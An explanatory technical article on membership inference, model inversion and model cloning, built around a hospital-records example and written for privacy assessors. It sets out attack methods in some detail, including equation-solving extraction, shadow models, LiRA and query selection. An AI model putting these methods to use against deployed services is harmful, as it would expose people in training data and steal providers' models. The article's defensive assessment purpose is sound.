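# Membership inference and model inversion carried out on a cloned model

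## What cloning, membership inference and model inversion are

A machine-learning model carries traces of its training data, which someone can sometimes recover just by sending it inputs and reading its outputs. In membership inference, an attacker tries to determine whether a given record was in a model's training set. In model inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct inputs that resemble the training data of a class or a person. In model extraction, or cloning, the attacker queries a private model and trains an imitation on its outputs. The attacker can then run the other two attacks on the clone.

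A hospital could train a model on its discharge records to predict a patient's main procedure, then sell the predictions by the query. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues built something very close to this in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016). They took 67,330 public records of Texas hospital stays and had a Google service train a model on 10,000 of them. The records listed causes of injury (such as drug misuse), diagnoses, procedures, age and race.

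An attacker who has one person's record and runs membership inference on such a model learns whether that person was among the 10,000. For a general hospital, this may reveal little beyond the person's stay. If the hospital trained the model only on people with a certain disease, membership reveals the diagnosis, which is the example *ML-Leaks* (Salem, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses to explain the harm. Model inversion doesn't require a record. The attacker picks a procedure and searches for the patient description that the model associates with it most strongly. The result is roughly a description of the typical case. Cloning exposes no patient on its own, but it gives the attacker a copy of the model to work on.

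### The query interface and the clone

The hospital's model is the original, which many papers call the target or victim model. Offering a model's predictions over a network without releasing the model is called machine learning as a service (MLaaS). In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) pointed out the tension between the owner's opening the interface to paying strangers and wanting to keep the model and its data confidential.

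How much an attacker can do depends on what the model returns for each query. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, list five types of output. From most to least informative, they are logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities), probabilities for every class, probabilities for only the top few classes, the top label with its score, and the label alone, which is called label-only access.

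Returning only the label makes membership inference less accurate but does not prevent it. On a version of the hospital model that Shokri and colleagues trained themselves, their attack classified 83% of records correctly when the interface returned every probability and 73% when it returned only the label. Random guessing would get 50%. Labels still reveal membership because the model makes different errors on members and non-members. Some interfaces also return an explanation with the label, such as a counterfactual, which is an altered version of the input that would get a different label. *XposedMIA* (2026) uses the distance between a record and its counterfactual as a sign of membership, with one query per record.

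To clone the original, an attacker sends it inputs and trains a new model to give the same answers. This is distillation, the ordinary technique of training a student model on a teacher model's outputs, minus the permission. The query budget is the number of inputs the attacker sends, and for simple models it can be tiny. A logistic regression with $d$ input features has $d+1$ unknown numbers, the weights $w$ and an offset $\beta$. Each probability $p$ that comes back gives one linear equation in them,

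$$w \cdot x + \beta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

so $d+1$ suitable queries settle the whole model. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 on average. Deep networks rarely offer such a shortcut; there the attacker falls back on training, and the clone comes out as an approximation.

Fidelity, the share of test inputs on which the clone and the original give the same label, measures how closely the clone approximates the original. It differs from accuracy, which is the share of inputs the clone labels correctly. If the hospital's model is wrong about one patient in ten, a clone that was always right would have a fidelity of only 90%, because it would not repeat the original's mistakes. Jagielski and colleagues add that membership inference benefits from a clone that also reproduces the original's confidence. Fidelity computed from labels doesn't measure confidence, so two clones with 95% fidelity could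 differ a good deal in what they reveal about the training data.

### Membership inference

Most membership attacks compute a score $s(x, y)$ for a record $x$ with true label $y$, and guess "member" when the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The simplest score is the negative of the loss, which *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) uses for its baseline attack. The loss is $-\ln f_y(x)$, where $f_y(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the true label. If the hospital's model gives a patient's actual procedure a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.01. At 0.60 it is 0.51. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so a low loss suggests membership.

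The hint is strongest when a model overfits, meaning it does much better on its training records than on new ones. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) shows that overfitting is enough to make members vulnerable, and that for some attacks the attacker's advantage is proportional to the gap between the two. Shokri and colleagues' figures for their Google-trained models follow the same pattern. Precision in these figures is the share of "member" guesses that are right, and blind guessing would give 0.5.

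| Training data | Classes | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Precision of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 2 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.503 |
| Shopping histories | 2 | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.505 |
| Shopping histories | 20 | 1.000 | 0.781 | 0.590 |
| Shopping histories | 100 | 0.999 | 0.659 | 0.935 |
| Texas hospital stays | 100 | 0.668 | 0.517 | 0.657 |

The hospital row doesn't quite fit. Its gap of 15 points is smaller than the 22 points of the 20-class shopping model, and yet it leaks more. Part of the reason may be the number of classes: Shokri and colleagues argue that a model with more classes has to retain more detail about its records in order to tell them apart. The type of model matters too. One Amazon-trained model had a wider gap than Google's on the same 100-class shopping data and leaked less, with a median precision of 0.84 against 0.94. Overfitting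 is the usual cause, then, but a provider who closes the accuracy gap has not necessarily closed the leak. (Differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how far any one record can change the outcome of training, goes at the leak itself.)

An attacker who sees a loss of 0.05 still has to know whether that is low for this kind of model. Shokri and colleagues' solution was the shadow model. The attacker collects records similar to the original model's training data, trains a shadow model on half of them, and then runs all of them through it. The attacker knows which records were used for training, so they can label each output "in" or "out". They then train a small attack model to tell the two apart and apply it to the original model's output for the record in question.

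The hospital attack used ten shadow models. Salem and colleagues found that one worked about as well. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, their attack with a single shadow model had a precision of 0.95 and a recall (the share of members found) of 0.95, compared with 0.95 and 0.94 for the older method with ten. They also tried an attack with no shadow model, which only applied a threshold to statistics such as the original model's highest probability, and it still worked on several datasets.

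Newer membership inference attacks correct for how easy a record is to predict, since any competent model will predict a typical record well whether or not the record was in its training set. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) describes attacks in which the tester estimates a record's difficulty from shadow models trained without it, and lowers its membership score if those models also predict it well.

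Lowering the threshold identifies more members (raising the true positive rate) but also mislabels more non-members as members (raising the false positive rate). The AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

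Carlini and colleagues object to judging attacks by average accuracy. An attack that identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for the rest has the same average accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time about every user, but only the first exposes anyone. In practice, the simple loss attack was right 60% of the time on a model trained on CIFAR-10, a ten-class collection of photographs. Yet among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where its guesses should have been most reliable, only 48% were members.

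They recommend reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. At that setting, the loss attack found no members. Suppose an attacker tests the 10,000 patients in a hospital model's training set and 10,000 other people, and finds 2% of the members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The attacker's list would correctly name 200 patients and wrongly include about ten other people. That would be a serious breach, even though the attack's average accuracy would be low. The number of outsiders tested also matters. With a million outsiders, the same false positive rate would add about a thousand false names, making the list close to worthless.

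### Model inversion

Inversion runs a classifier backwards. In the version that Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart published in 2015, and that Tramèr and colleagues restate, the attacker fixes a class $i$ and looks for the input to which the model gives the highest probability of that class:

$$x_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{x} f_i(x)$$

*ML-DOCTOR* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. The attacker starts from noise and computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the probability $f_i(x)$ fastest. The attacker then moves the input a step in that direction and repeats the process until the probability passes a preset level. Computing gradients requires white-box access, meaning full access to the model's parameters. An attacker who can only query the model has to estimate the gradients by trial, with each query depending on earlier answers, and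 the number of queries grows quickly.

Shokri and colleagues objected that model inversion produces an average of the features that characterise a class, not a record from the training set. Fredrikson's reconstructed faces were recognisable because each class was a single person, and an average of many photographs of one person looks like that person. When Shokri and colleagues inverted a CIFAR-10 model, whose classes are things like airplanes, frogs and trucks, the images were unrecognisable. The hospital's model is closer to the CIFAR-10 model. Inverting the class "hip replacement" would blend everybody in the training data who had one, and the result would look much the same without any particular patient's record.

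The objection holds for the basic formula and for classes with many people in them, but it is much weaker when a class is one person. Methods have also changed, partly because the plain search works poorly on deep networks, where it tends to produce patterns that score highly but depict nothing. Attackers now often search among the outputs of a generative model trained on public images, which keeps the results realistic. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Inversion Attacks*, define inversion broadly enough to include recovering actual training data, though they also find that attacks usually yield representative examples, attributes or part of the data. Realistic results also call for some suspicion, because a generator trained on public faces will produce a convincing face whether or not that face was in the private data.

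### Clones and shadow models

Clones and shadow models are easy to confuse because researchers describe both as imitating the original model. They differ in where their training labels come from. Liu and colleagues build both from the same kind of auxiliary dataset. For a shadow model, the tester trains on part of the dataset with the records' own labels, without using the original. For a clone, the tester sends the records to the original and trains on the probabilities it returns.

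A shadow model is useful because the tester knows exactly which records it was trained on. Cloning gives an attacker a model that behaves like the original, but not a list of the original's members. The clone is trained on the attacker's queries, which need not include any of the hospital's patients, so a careless membership attack on the clone may identify those queries instead. A provider that clones its own model for a test can check every guess because it knows who was in the original's training set.

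In some recent membership inference attacks, the shadow models are partly clones of the target. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, replace the usual hundreds of independent shadow models with a few that they train to copy the target's behaviour, and they get better results with less than 5% of the computation. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* also covers an attack that distils the target into a student model and uses the student's losses at successive stages of training to infer membership.

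### Why attack a clone at all

An attacker with query access can run membership inference on the original model and, with some effort, model inversion too. Attacking an imperfect copy is only worthwhile if it has some advantage over attacking the original.

Attacking a clone saves money because the attacker pays to build it once and can then run it at will, whereas inversion by query requires payment for every step of every search. In a 2016 test on a face-recognition model, Tramèr and colleagues needed about a twentieth as many queries this way. The attacker can also inspect the clone's gradients and internal layers, which gives white-box access in place of black-box access, although the clone's gradients only approximate the original's. Jagielski and colleagues call this use of extraction "reconnaissance". Finally, the provider's logs record the cloning queries but none of the later work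 on the clone, so any monitoring or limit at the interface has to take effect during the cloning.

In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, Wang and Luan (2026) still present extraction as a step towards inversion and the recovery of training data. As evidence, they cite Tramèr and colleagues' paper, which was then ten years old.

Liu and colleagues found, however, that models more open to membership inference were harder to clone. Across five network designs and four image datasets, the correlation between the success of the two attacks was −0.821. They attribute this to overfitting, which makes membership inference easier and cloning harder. For ResNet18, a standard network, the clone agreed with the original on 93% of inputs when sorting simple pictures of clothing, but on only 52% when sorting more varied photographs. The membership attack did 68% better on the photographs. Those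 membership figures come from attacks on the original models, so they don't measure how much of the signal survives in a clone.

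## What a clone can carry over from the original's training data

An attacker who clones the hospital's model never gets hold of a patient record. Anything the clone reveals about the patients has come through the original's answers, along a chain:

$$\text{training records} \;\rightarrow\; \text{original} \;\rightarrow\; \text{answers} \;\rightarrow\; \text{clone}$$

Each step from the training records to the clone can lose information. Training compresses the records into a set of weights, which retain hardly any information about many of the patients. The original model's answers cover only the inputs that the attacker sent, in as much detail as the interface returns. The clone then fits those answers imperfectly, and a small network or a short training run will fail to reproduce some of the original's quirks.

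### The limit on any attack

The data-processing inequality states that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Let $B$ be 1 if a certain patient's record was in the training set and 0 if it wasn't. Write $M$ for the original, $A$ for the attacker's queries and the answers to them, and $C$ for the clone. Then

$$I(B;C) \le I(B;A) \le I(B;M),$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how far knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In terms of attacks, the best attack on the clone cannot beat the best attack on the answers that went into it. The reason is simple. Training a clone takes the answers and some random choices, such as the starting weights, and nothing else from the hospital. Anyone holding the answers could train the clone themselves and run whatever attack they liked on it, so every attack on the clone is already an attack on the answers.

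The same limit applies to error rates, which matter more to a provider than mutual information does. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, treat membership as a statistical test between two distributions, $P$ and $Q$, of what the attacker observes without and with the record. For each false positive rate $\alpha$, they define the smallest share of members that any test $\phi$ must miss:

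$$T(P,Q)(\alpha) = \inf\{\beta_\phi : \alpha_\phi \le \alpha\}.$$

Processing the observations can raise this curve but never lower it. So if the best attack on the answers finds 5% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, no attack on the clone will find 6% at that rate. *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) discusses a theorem of David Blackwell's that establishes the converse. If one pair of distributions is harder to tell apart than another at every false positive rate, some processing step turns the easier pair into the harder one.

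All of this assumes that the answers are the clone's only link to the patients. If the attacker starts from a public model that someone else trained on the same patients' data, a membership attack on the clone could succeed even if the hospital's answers leaked nothing.

### How much a lossy copy might lose

Suppose that each answer yields a score with a standard deviation of 1, and that the average score is half a standard deviation higher when the patient's record was in the training set. One such answer is weak evidence. Over ten independent answers, the sum of the scores shifts by 5 while its standard deviation grows only to $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$, so the two cases lie 1.58 standard deviations apart. In general, $k$ answers give a separation of $d = 0.5\sqrt{k}$, and the best test has

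$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the clone preserves only as much of the signal as five answers would carry, the AUC falls from 0.87 to 0.79.

| Signal, in answers | Separation $d$ | AUC | Members found at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 1.12 | 0.79 | 2.4% |
| 10 | 1.58 | 0.87 | 6.6% |

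Halving the signal lowers the AUC only modestly but removes almost two-thirds of the identifiable members (last column). The numbers are invented, and assuming that answers are independent overstates the attacker's success. Answers from one model tend to be correlated, so ten real answers would usually give the attacker less information than ten in this example.

The table also shows that an attack on a clone can beat a direct attack. An attacker who sends the original only one query, about the patient, gets an AUC of 0.64, while an attack on the clone, which was built from many answers, gets 0.79. This doesn't contradict the inequality, which compares the best attacks on the same set of answers. The single query was never part of the clone's training, so the inequality doesn't apply to this comparison.

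Direct attacks also fall short for practical reasons. The attacker may use a crude score such as the loss, run out of budget, or lack the gradients that a clone supplies. In label-only model inversion, for example, searching a clone has worked better than searching the original. If a provider's test finds more members through the clone than through the original, then the direct attack was too weak to measure what the original leaks.

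### The likelihood-ratio attack

Measuring what a clone retains of the original's training data requires an attack close to the best available. Since 2021, researchers have mostly used the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced alongside their argument against judging attacks by average accuracy. LiRA works as follows for one patient's record $x$ with true label $y$.

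1. The tester trains many shadow models on random samples of similar data, half of them with the record (the IN models) and half without it (the OUT models).
2. The tester queries each shadow model for the probability $p$ of the true label and converts it to $\phi(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Raw probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, while the converted scores roughly follow a bell curve.
3. The tester fits one normal distribution to the IN scores and another to the OUT scores, which takes two means and two variances.
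4. The tester queries the target model for the same record and converts the result to $\phi_{\text{obs}}$.
5. The tester computes the ratio

$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\phi_{\text{obs}} \mid \mathcal{N}(\mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma^2_{\text{in}}))}{p(\phi_{\text{obs}} \mid \mathcal{N}(\mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma^2_{\text{out}}))}$$

and guesses "member" if it exceeds a threshold.

Whether a loss of 0.05 is low depends on the patient. That loss corresponds to a probability of 0.95 and a converted score of 2.94. Suppose the OUT scores for a patient with a rare combination of diagnoses average 0 and the IN scores average 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The likelihood ratio is then about 76, which is strong evidence of membership. For a routine patient with averages of 2.9 and 3.1, the same loss gives a ratio of about 1, which is not evidence either way, although a single threshold on the loss would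 treat the two patients alike.

The ratio is based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which shows that the best test at a fixed false positive rate is a threshold on the likelihood ratio. LiRA computes the ratio from one number instead of the whole model, so it is the best test only among those that use that number alone, and only as far as the bell curves fit the number's distribution.

Carlini and colleagues trained 256 shadow models for most of their tests. Each record appears in half of the training sets, so the same models can be used to test every record. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 8.4% of the members on CIFAR-10, 27.6% on CIFAR-100 and 1.4% on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text. The plain loss attack found 0%, 0% and 0.1%, respectively. An offline version of LiRA trains only OUT models, before the tester knows which records to test, and checks whether the target's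 score is improbably high for a non-member. With the same number of models and the same false positive rate, it found at most a fifth fewer members than the full attack.

LiRA is still the usual benchmark for testers who have the resources to train shadow models, but its headline figures depend on how the target was trained. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, repeated the CIFAR-10 test, and the attack identified 10.3% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. That fell to 2.7% when they used stronger standard measures against overfitting, and to 0.5% when they also started from a model pretrained on other images. Accuracy on new images rose from 93.6% to 94.1% and then 97.0%. They also found that thresholds set on shadow models transfer badly to a target that generalises well. On the version with the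 stronger measures, a threshold meant to give a false positive rate of 0.001% gave 0.033% on average, with wide variation between targets. An attacker working on a clone has at least this problem, because they have no list of members to use to correct the threshold.

### LiRA on a distilled model

Some engineers had proposed distillation as a privacy measure, reasoning that a student model never trained on the private records can't expose them. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*. Their teacher corresponds to the original and their student to the clone, and they point out that the results carry over to model extraction, where the attacker inspects a local copy without sending the original any of the target records.

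LiRA has two adaptations for attacking a distilled student model. Transfer LiRA trains shadow teachers with and without the record, fits bell curves to their outputs, and scores the student's output against those curves. Its calibration involves no distillation, so the attack relies on the student and teacher giving similar predictions. End-to-End LiRA also distils each shadow teacher into a shadow student and fits the curves to the shadow students' outputs, so the curves reflect any distortion that distillation introduces. This requires the tester to know which inputs the student was trained on. That is a demanding assumption for an outsider attacking somebody else's student, but an attacker who builds a clone chose those inputs and already has them.

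The experiments used four data sets, including the hospital stays from the running example. For each record, Jagielski and colleagues measured how often the attack was right about membership across more than a thousand trained models, first on teachers and then on students. The last column below shows that the least-protected 5% of records gained little protection.

| Data set | Teacher's records | Inputs for the student | Drop in attack accuracy for the least-protected 5% |
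|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 30,000 | 14,725 | under 8 points |
| Purchase100 (shopping histories) | 20,000 | 20,000 | under 5 points |
| Texas100 (hospital stays) | 20,000 | 20,000 | under 4 points |
| WikiText103 (text) | 500,000 | the remaining records | no figure given |

On WikiText103, too, many records were about as exposed after distillation as before. The attack's average accuracy fell on every data set, as did the share of members it found at low false positive rates, so distillation protects the typical record but does little for some others. The 5% figure needs some care because a record that the attack could barely detect on the teacher has little room to drop. But according to the paper, these records varied widely in how exposed they were before distillation, so the group isn't made up only of patients who were already safe.

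Records that were easy to detect on the teacher tended to be easy to detect on the student too. A provider can therefore start with the records that a test on the original detects. By the same logic, a well-regularised original, like those Jebreel and colleagues trained, would probably leak less through a clone, though Jagielski and colleagues' experiments don't establish this.

The attacker in these tests was strong because they held the target records in advance and could train shadow models on them. The paper also tested a weaker attacker, who had no access to the teacher and had to train stand-in teachers on similar data. On CIFAR-10, this attacker still found as many as 1% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, ten times the rate of guessing. However, the members in that experiment were the student's training records, not the teacher's. In a cloning attack, those records are the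 attacker's own queries, so the result is of little use for judging the risk to the hospital's patients. It is more useful to a provider who suspects that a competitor's model is a clone and wants to link it to queries in the provider's logs.

### Answers about other records

If the student never trained on a private record, the trace of that record must be in the teacher's answers about other inputs. Jagielski and colleagues looked for it by attacking those answers alone, without using a student or querying the teacher about the private record.

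Their example is a photograph of a red parrot from CIFAR-10. They trained thousands of shadow teachers, some with the photograph and some without it, and compared the two groups' answers on the student's images. The answers visibly differed on only a few images, but the ten most informative images were enough to judge correctly 73% of the time whether a teacher had trained on the parrot. Only two of the ten showed birds. The others came from different classes but had similar red hues, and teachers trained on the parrot gave them slightly higher "bird" scores. In the terms of the worked example, ten independent answers would give 73% accuracy if each shifted by about 0.4 of a standard deviation.

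Jagielski and colleagues had to change LiRA in two ways to find this signal. They scored each of the student's images on the target's class ("bird", for the parrot) instead of the image's own class, and they kept only the ten images with the widest gap between the IN and OUT averages instead of multiplying the likelihood ratios of all the images. Without these changes, the attack did no better than guessing. With them, it found 0.1% of members across CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 0.01%. Because that share is small and the attack needed 4,000 shadow models, they present the method as an explanation of the leak, not as a practical attack. For some records, however, it was nearly as accurate as attacking the teacher directly, and the hospital data had the most such records.

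Attacks on the student did better than this attack on the answers, even though the student is derived only from the answers. By the data-processing inequality, some attack on the answers must do at least as well as the one on the student, but evidently nobody had found it. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that training a student interpolates between the answers and so makes the information in them easier to extract. Building the clone can therefore help an attacker analyze the answers, as well as save queries.

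Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, isolated the same effect by using data with no underlying rule to learn. They trained a classifier built on GPT-2, an early language model, to memorise 6,000 random number sequences, each randomly assigned to one of 1,000 classes. They then trained students on the classifier's full probabilities for some of the sequences and tested them on the rest. Students trained on 20% of the sequences classified 21% of the held-out ones correctly, and those trained on 80% classified 65% correctly, compared with 0.1% expected from guessing.

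In two-class logistic regression, the leak becomes total once the student has the teacher's raw scores on about $d$ records, where $d$ is the number of input features. The student can then recover the teacher's weights, as in the equation-solving attack on simple models, and with them every label the teacher memorised. A teacher can memorise random labels for up to about $2d$ records. With 1,600 features and about 2,000 records, a student given the teacher's scores on four-fifths of the records predicted at least 99% of the remaining labels correctly.

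Another of their experiments comes closer to membership inference. They trained a small network, the teacher, to add numbers modulo 113 using 3,830 of the 12,769 possible sums, and stopped when it had memorised those sums but not learned the rule. Students trained on enough of the teacher's answers reached 100% accuracy on the teacher's training sums that had been withheld from them, but did no better than the teacher on sums outside its training set. The students' accuracy therefore distinguished sums the teacher had trained on from sums that neither model had trained on.

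In all these experiments, the student's inputs were part of the teacher's training set, which an attacker on the hospital's model would seldom have. The data were also artificial and chosen to force memorisation. The results prove that the leak is possible, but not how large it would be for a real model.

A model's outputs can carry information even when the inputs are meaningless. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses a set-up in which a student trains on random noise, copying only outputs that played no part in the teacher's task. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a student that copies three such outputs can classify more than half of a set of handwritten digits correctly, against 10% by guessing. The student gains skill at the task, not information about which examples were in the teacher's training data, and it starts from the same weights as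 the teacher. An attacker would have those starting weights only if the provider had built on a public model and the attacker knew which one.

### What makes the leak larger or smaller

A clone leaks more when the inputs used to train it resemble the original's training records. CIFAR-10 contains many near-duplicate photographs, and Jagielski and colleagues had removed 5,275 of them before splitting the data. When they put the duplicates back, teacher records with a near-copy among the student's inputs became clearly easier to detect. The student was no more accurate, at about 87.5% with the duplicates and 88% without. Likewise, an attacker whose queries happen to include near-copies of the hospital's records will build a clone that leaks more.

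Unexpectedly, the student leaked more when the teacher labelled unrelated inputs. When the CIFAR-10 teacher labelled images from CIFAR-100, which shares no classes with it, the student's accuracy fell from 88% to about 85% and the attack improved. The teacher spread its probability over more classes for these unfamiliar images, which left more room for traces of the training data. Picking the CIFAR-100 images with the most spread-out predictions increased the leak further. This is relevant to cloning because the attacker often has no data like the original's and uses whatever is public. A provider also can't infer a clone's leakage from its accuracy, since the less accurate clone leaked more here.

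Temperature has a similar effect. Someone distilling a model can divide the raw scores by a number $H$, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. A high temperature flattens the probabilities, and a low one concentrates them on a single label. Lowering $H$ from 4 to 0.1 cut the number of members found at a false positive rate of 0.1% to roughly a quarter, with little change in accuracy. Behrens and Zdeborová likewise found that high temperatures passed on more of what the teacher had memorised, and that at 0.1 their students behaved as if there were no teacher. An earlier defence proposal reported that high temperatures reduce leakage, but Jagielski and colleagues suspect that its students leaked less because they were less accurate. A low temperature protects only against an attacker who has just the student, because anyone who also has the teacher's answers can multiply the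 scores by $H$ to undo the scaling.

Jagielski and colleagues also tested poisoning, in which an attacker plants records with false labels in the teacher's training set to make other, targeted records easier to detect. This worked on the teacher, and the leak through the teacher's answers grew correspondingly, so distillation gave no extra protection. The attacker needs a way to insert training data, which query access alone doesn't provide.

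### Distillation into a different kind of model

Later work has extended these tests from image and tabular classifiers to language models. Distilled language models can also reveal which records their teachers were trained on. In *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (2025), the AUC of membership inference against students made with one common method averaged about 70% of the AUC against the teacher. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) detect records that the teacher received only during distillation.

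A student that doesn't receive the teacher's full input is a harder test of what carries over. A graph neural network makes predictions about items in a network, such as papers linked by citations, from each item's own features and those of its neighbours. In *Unveiling Graph Copycats*, Agbaje, Anjum and colleagues (2026) distilled four types of graph network into simple networks that use an item's features and ignore the links. Their attacker can query the student for probabilities and knows roughly how it is built, but has no access to the teacher. It also needs an auxiliary graph that resembles the private one. The experiments split each of the eight data sets in half to supply the two graphs, so the auxiliary data resembled the private data about as closely as an attacker could hope for.

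The attack trains a reference model on the auxiliary graph, without distillation, and compares its outputs with the student's. When the teacher and student had trained on the same graph, the AUC reached 0.96 to 0.97 on three citation data sets. Those figures don't isolate leakage from the teacher, because the student had also trained on the private items. Without the reference model, the AUC on one of the three data sets fell from 0.96 to 0.13. The paper presents this as a collapse of the attack, but an AUC that far below 0.5 means the scores still separated members from non-members but ranked them in reverse.

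Cloning more closely resembles the setting in which student and teacher trained on separate data. In that setting, the attacker subtracts the reference model's confidence on an item from the student's and flags it as a member if the difference is higher than usual for a non-member with the same features. Agbaje and colleagues report precision of up to 0.90 at a 1% false positive rate, and conclude that distillation leaves members exposed even when the two models' data sets differ.

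The precision figures are weaker evidence than they look. With this method, precision is between 0.887 and 0.901 for every network, data set and false positive rate, whether the AUC is 0.79 or 0.51. An attack with an AUC of 0.51 is barely better than guessing, so its precision shouldn't match that of a good attack. Nearly all the values are 0.889, or eight-ninths, which is the precision random flagging would give on a test set with eight members for every non-member. The AUCs are a better guide. On the two smallest citation data sets they range from 0.59 to 0.79, so some membership signal survives the change of model and data. On a Facebook graph they range from 0.51 to 0.58.

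## Building a test clone and measuring how close it is

To find out what a clone of the hospital's model would leak, an assessor has to build one, which means deciding what kind of attacker to imitate. The assessor chooses which outputs the attacker sees, where the query inputs come from, what kind of model the clone is and how many queries the attacker can make. Choices that favor the attacker give something close to a worst case. If the choices restrict the attacker too much, the clone may be a poor copy that leaks little, and the assessor may wrongly conclude that the original is safe.

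### What the interface returns

If a simple model returns probabilities, an attacker can build a clone without training it. The equation-solving attack recovers a binary logistic regression with $d$ features from $d+1$ probabilities. In Tramèr and colleagues' 2016 tests, clones built this way gave the same label as the original on every input tried, and their probabilities differed by less than a billionth. The largest model took 113 queries, which would have cost under ten cents at Google's prices that year. The number of queries depends on the number of features, not on the size of the training set, so training on more patients wouldn't make such a model harder to copy.

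With more than two classes, the equations are no longer linear, so the attacker adjusts the clone step by step until its probabilities match the original's, much as in ordinary training. For multiclass logistic regression, this method still recovered the original with about one query per unknown parameter. For a neural network, the search can stop at a clone that is close to the original but that no small adjustment improves. When the interface returned only labels, Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries for these models.

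Jagielski and colleagues computed the weights of a two-layer network from very precise outputs, without training a clone. They doubt that training can achieve the same for deep networks. For networks with random weights, the number of examples that gradient descent needs can grow exponentially with depth. Real networks don't have random weights, so this result describes the worst case, but it explains why a trained clone is usually an approximation.

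### Where the queries come from

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) distinguishes attackers who hold data from the original model's domain, or a similar one, from those who have no real data. An attacker of the first kind might target the hospital's model using discharge records from another state. In distillation experiments, both near-copies of the training records and quite unrelated inputs have increased leakage, so it makes sense to test more than one data source.

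In Knockoff Nets, a 2019 method described in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), the attacker sends the original model a sample of ImageNet, a large public photograph collection, and trains a ready-made public network on the probabilities the model returns. The attacker doesn't need to know the original's design, its training data or even what its classes mean.

Other methods try to select the most informative inputs to query. In each round, ActiveThief uses the half-trained clone to find inputs spread widely across the pool, queries the target model with them, and retrains the clone. Liang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited*, tried this selection rule on commercial services and found little benefit. On one set of faces it gained less than a point of fidelity over random selection, and on another it always did worse. They suggest that the early clone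 is too poor to guide the selection well, and that by the time it improves, no queries are left.

Karmakar and Basu (2023), in *Marich*, designed a selection method for an attacker who sees only labels. In each round, it keeps the inputs about which the current clone is most unsure, thins them to a varied subset, and picks those closest to earlier queries that the clone still gets wrong. With 1,070 public news articles, it cloned a news classifier that was 98.7% accurate, and the clone reached 87.0%. The best rival selection method reached 76.4%. A photograph classifier was harder: 8,429 queries turned a 91.8% accurate original into a 56.1% accurate clone. (Karmakar and Basu also report membership attacks that work nearly as well on the clones, but for this model the members were photographs and the non-members handwritten letters, which are easy to tell apart anyway.)

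An attacker with no data can train a generator to invent the queries. In the basic scheme that *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) describes, the generator looks for inputs on which the clone and the original disagree most, and the clone is then trained to match the original on them. Training the generator properly requires the original's gradients, which the attacker doesn't have, so many methods use the clone's instead. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) puts the number of queries in the millions, compared with thousands for Knockoff Nets. One reason for the high number is that an untrained generator produces pure noise, and Liang and colleagues note that commercial services reject noise images. *DiMEx* (2026) avoids the noisy start by searching for queries with a diffusion model, a pretrained image generator. For a hospital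 model, though, comparable records are public, so a test with real data is more realistic.

### Architecture, budget and commercial platforms

Liang and colleagues' study is also the best guide to the remaining choices, because they cloned facial-emotion and sentiment services whose design they couldn't see, from companies including Amazon, Microsoft and Face++. The clone's architecture made little difference, apart from one outdated network that did badly. On the two emotion services where they compared larger and smaller versions of the same network, fidelity differed by less than 0.6 points.

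The training method mattered far more. One clone of Amazon's sentiment service had a fidelity of 36% when trained from random weights and 85% when trained from a pretrained language model. Another clone's fidelity ranged from 43% to 81% depending on the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights. An assessor should therefore start from a good pretrained model where one exists, after checking that its training data does not include the same patients.

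More queries generally raise fidelity, with diminishing returns. On Microsoft's emotion service, fidelity was 69% after 256 queries, 83% after about 8,200 and 84% after about 12,200. *GraphIP-Bench* (2026) found a similar plateau for a common family of attacks on graph networks. With language models, more queries can lower fidelity. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) found that two of four methods lost fidelity sharply at 10,000 queries. A plot of fidelity against query budget is more useful than a single figure because it shows whether the assessor stopped too early.

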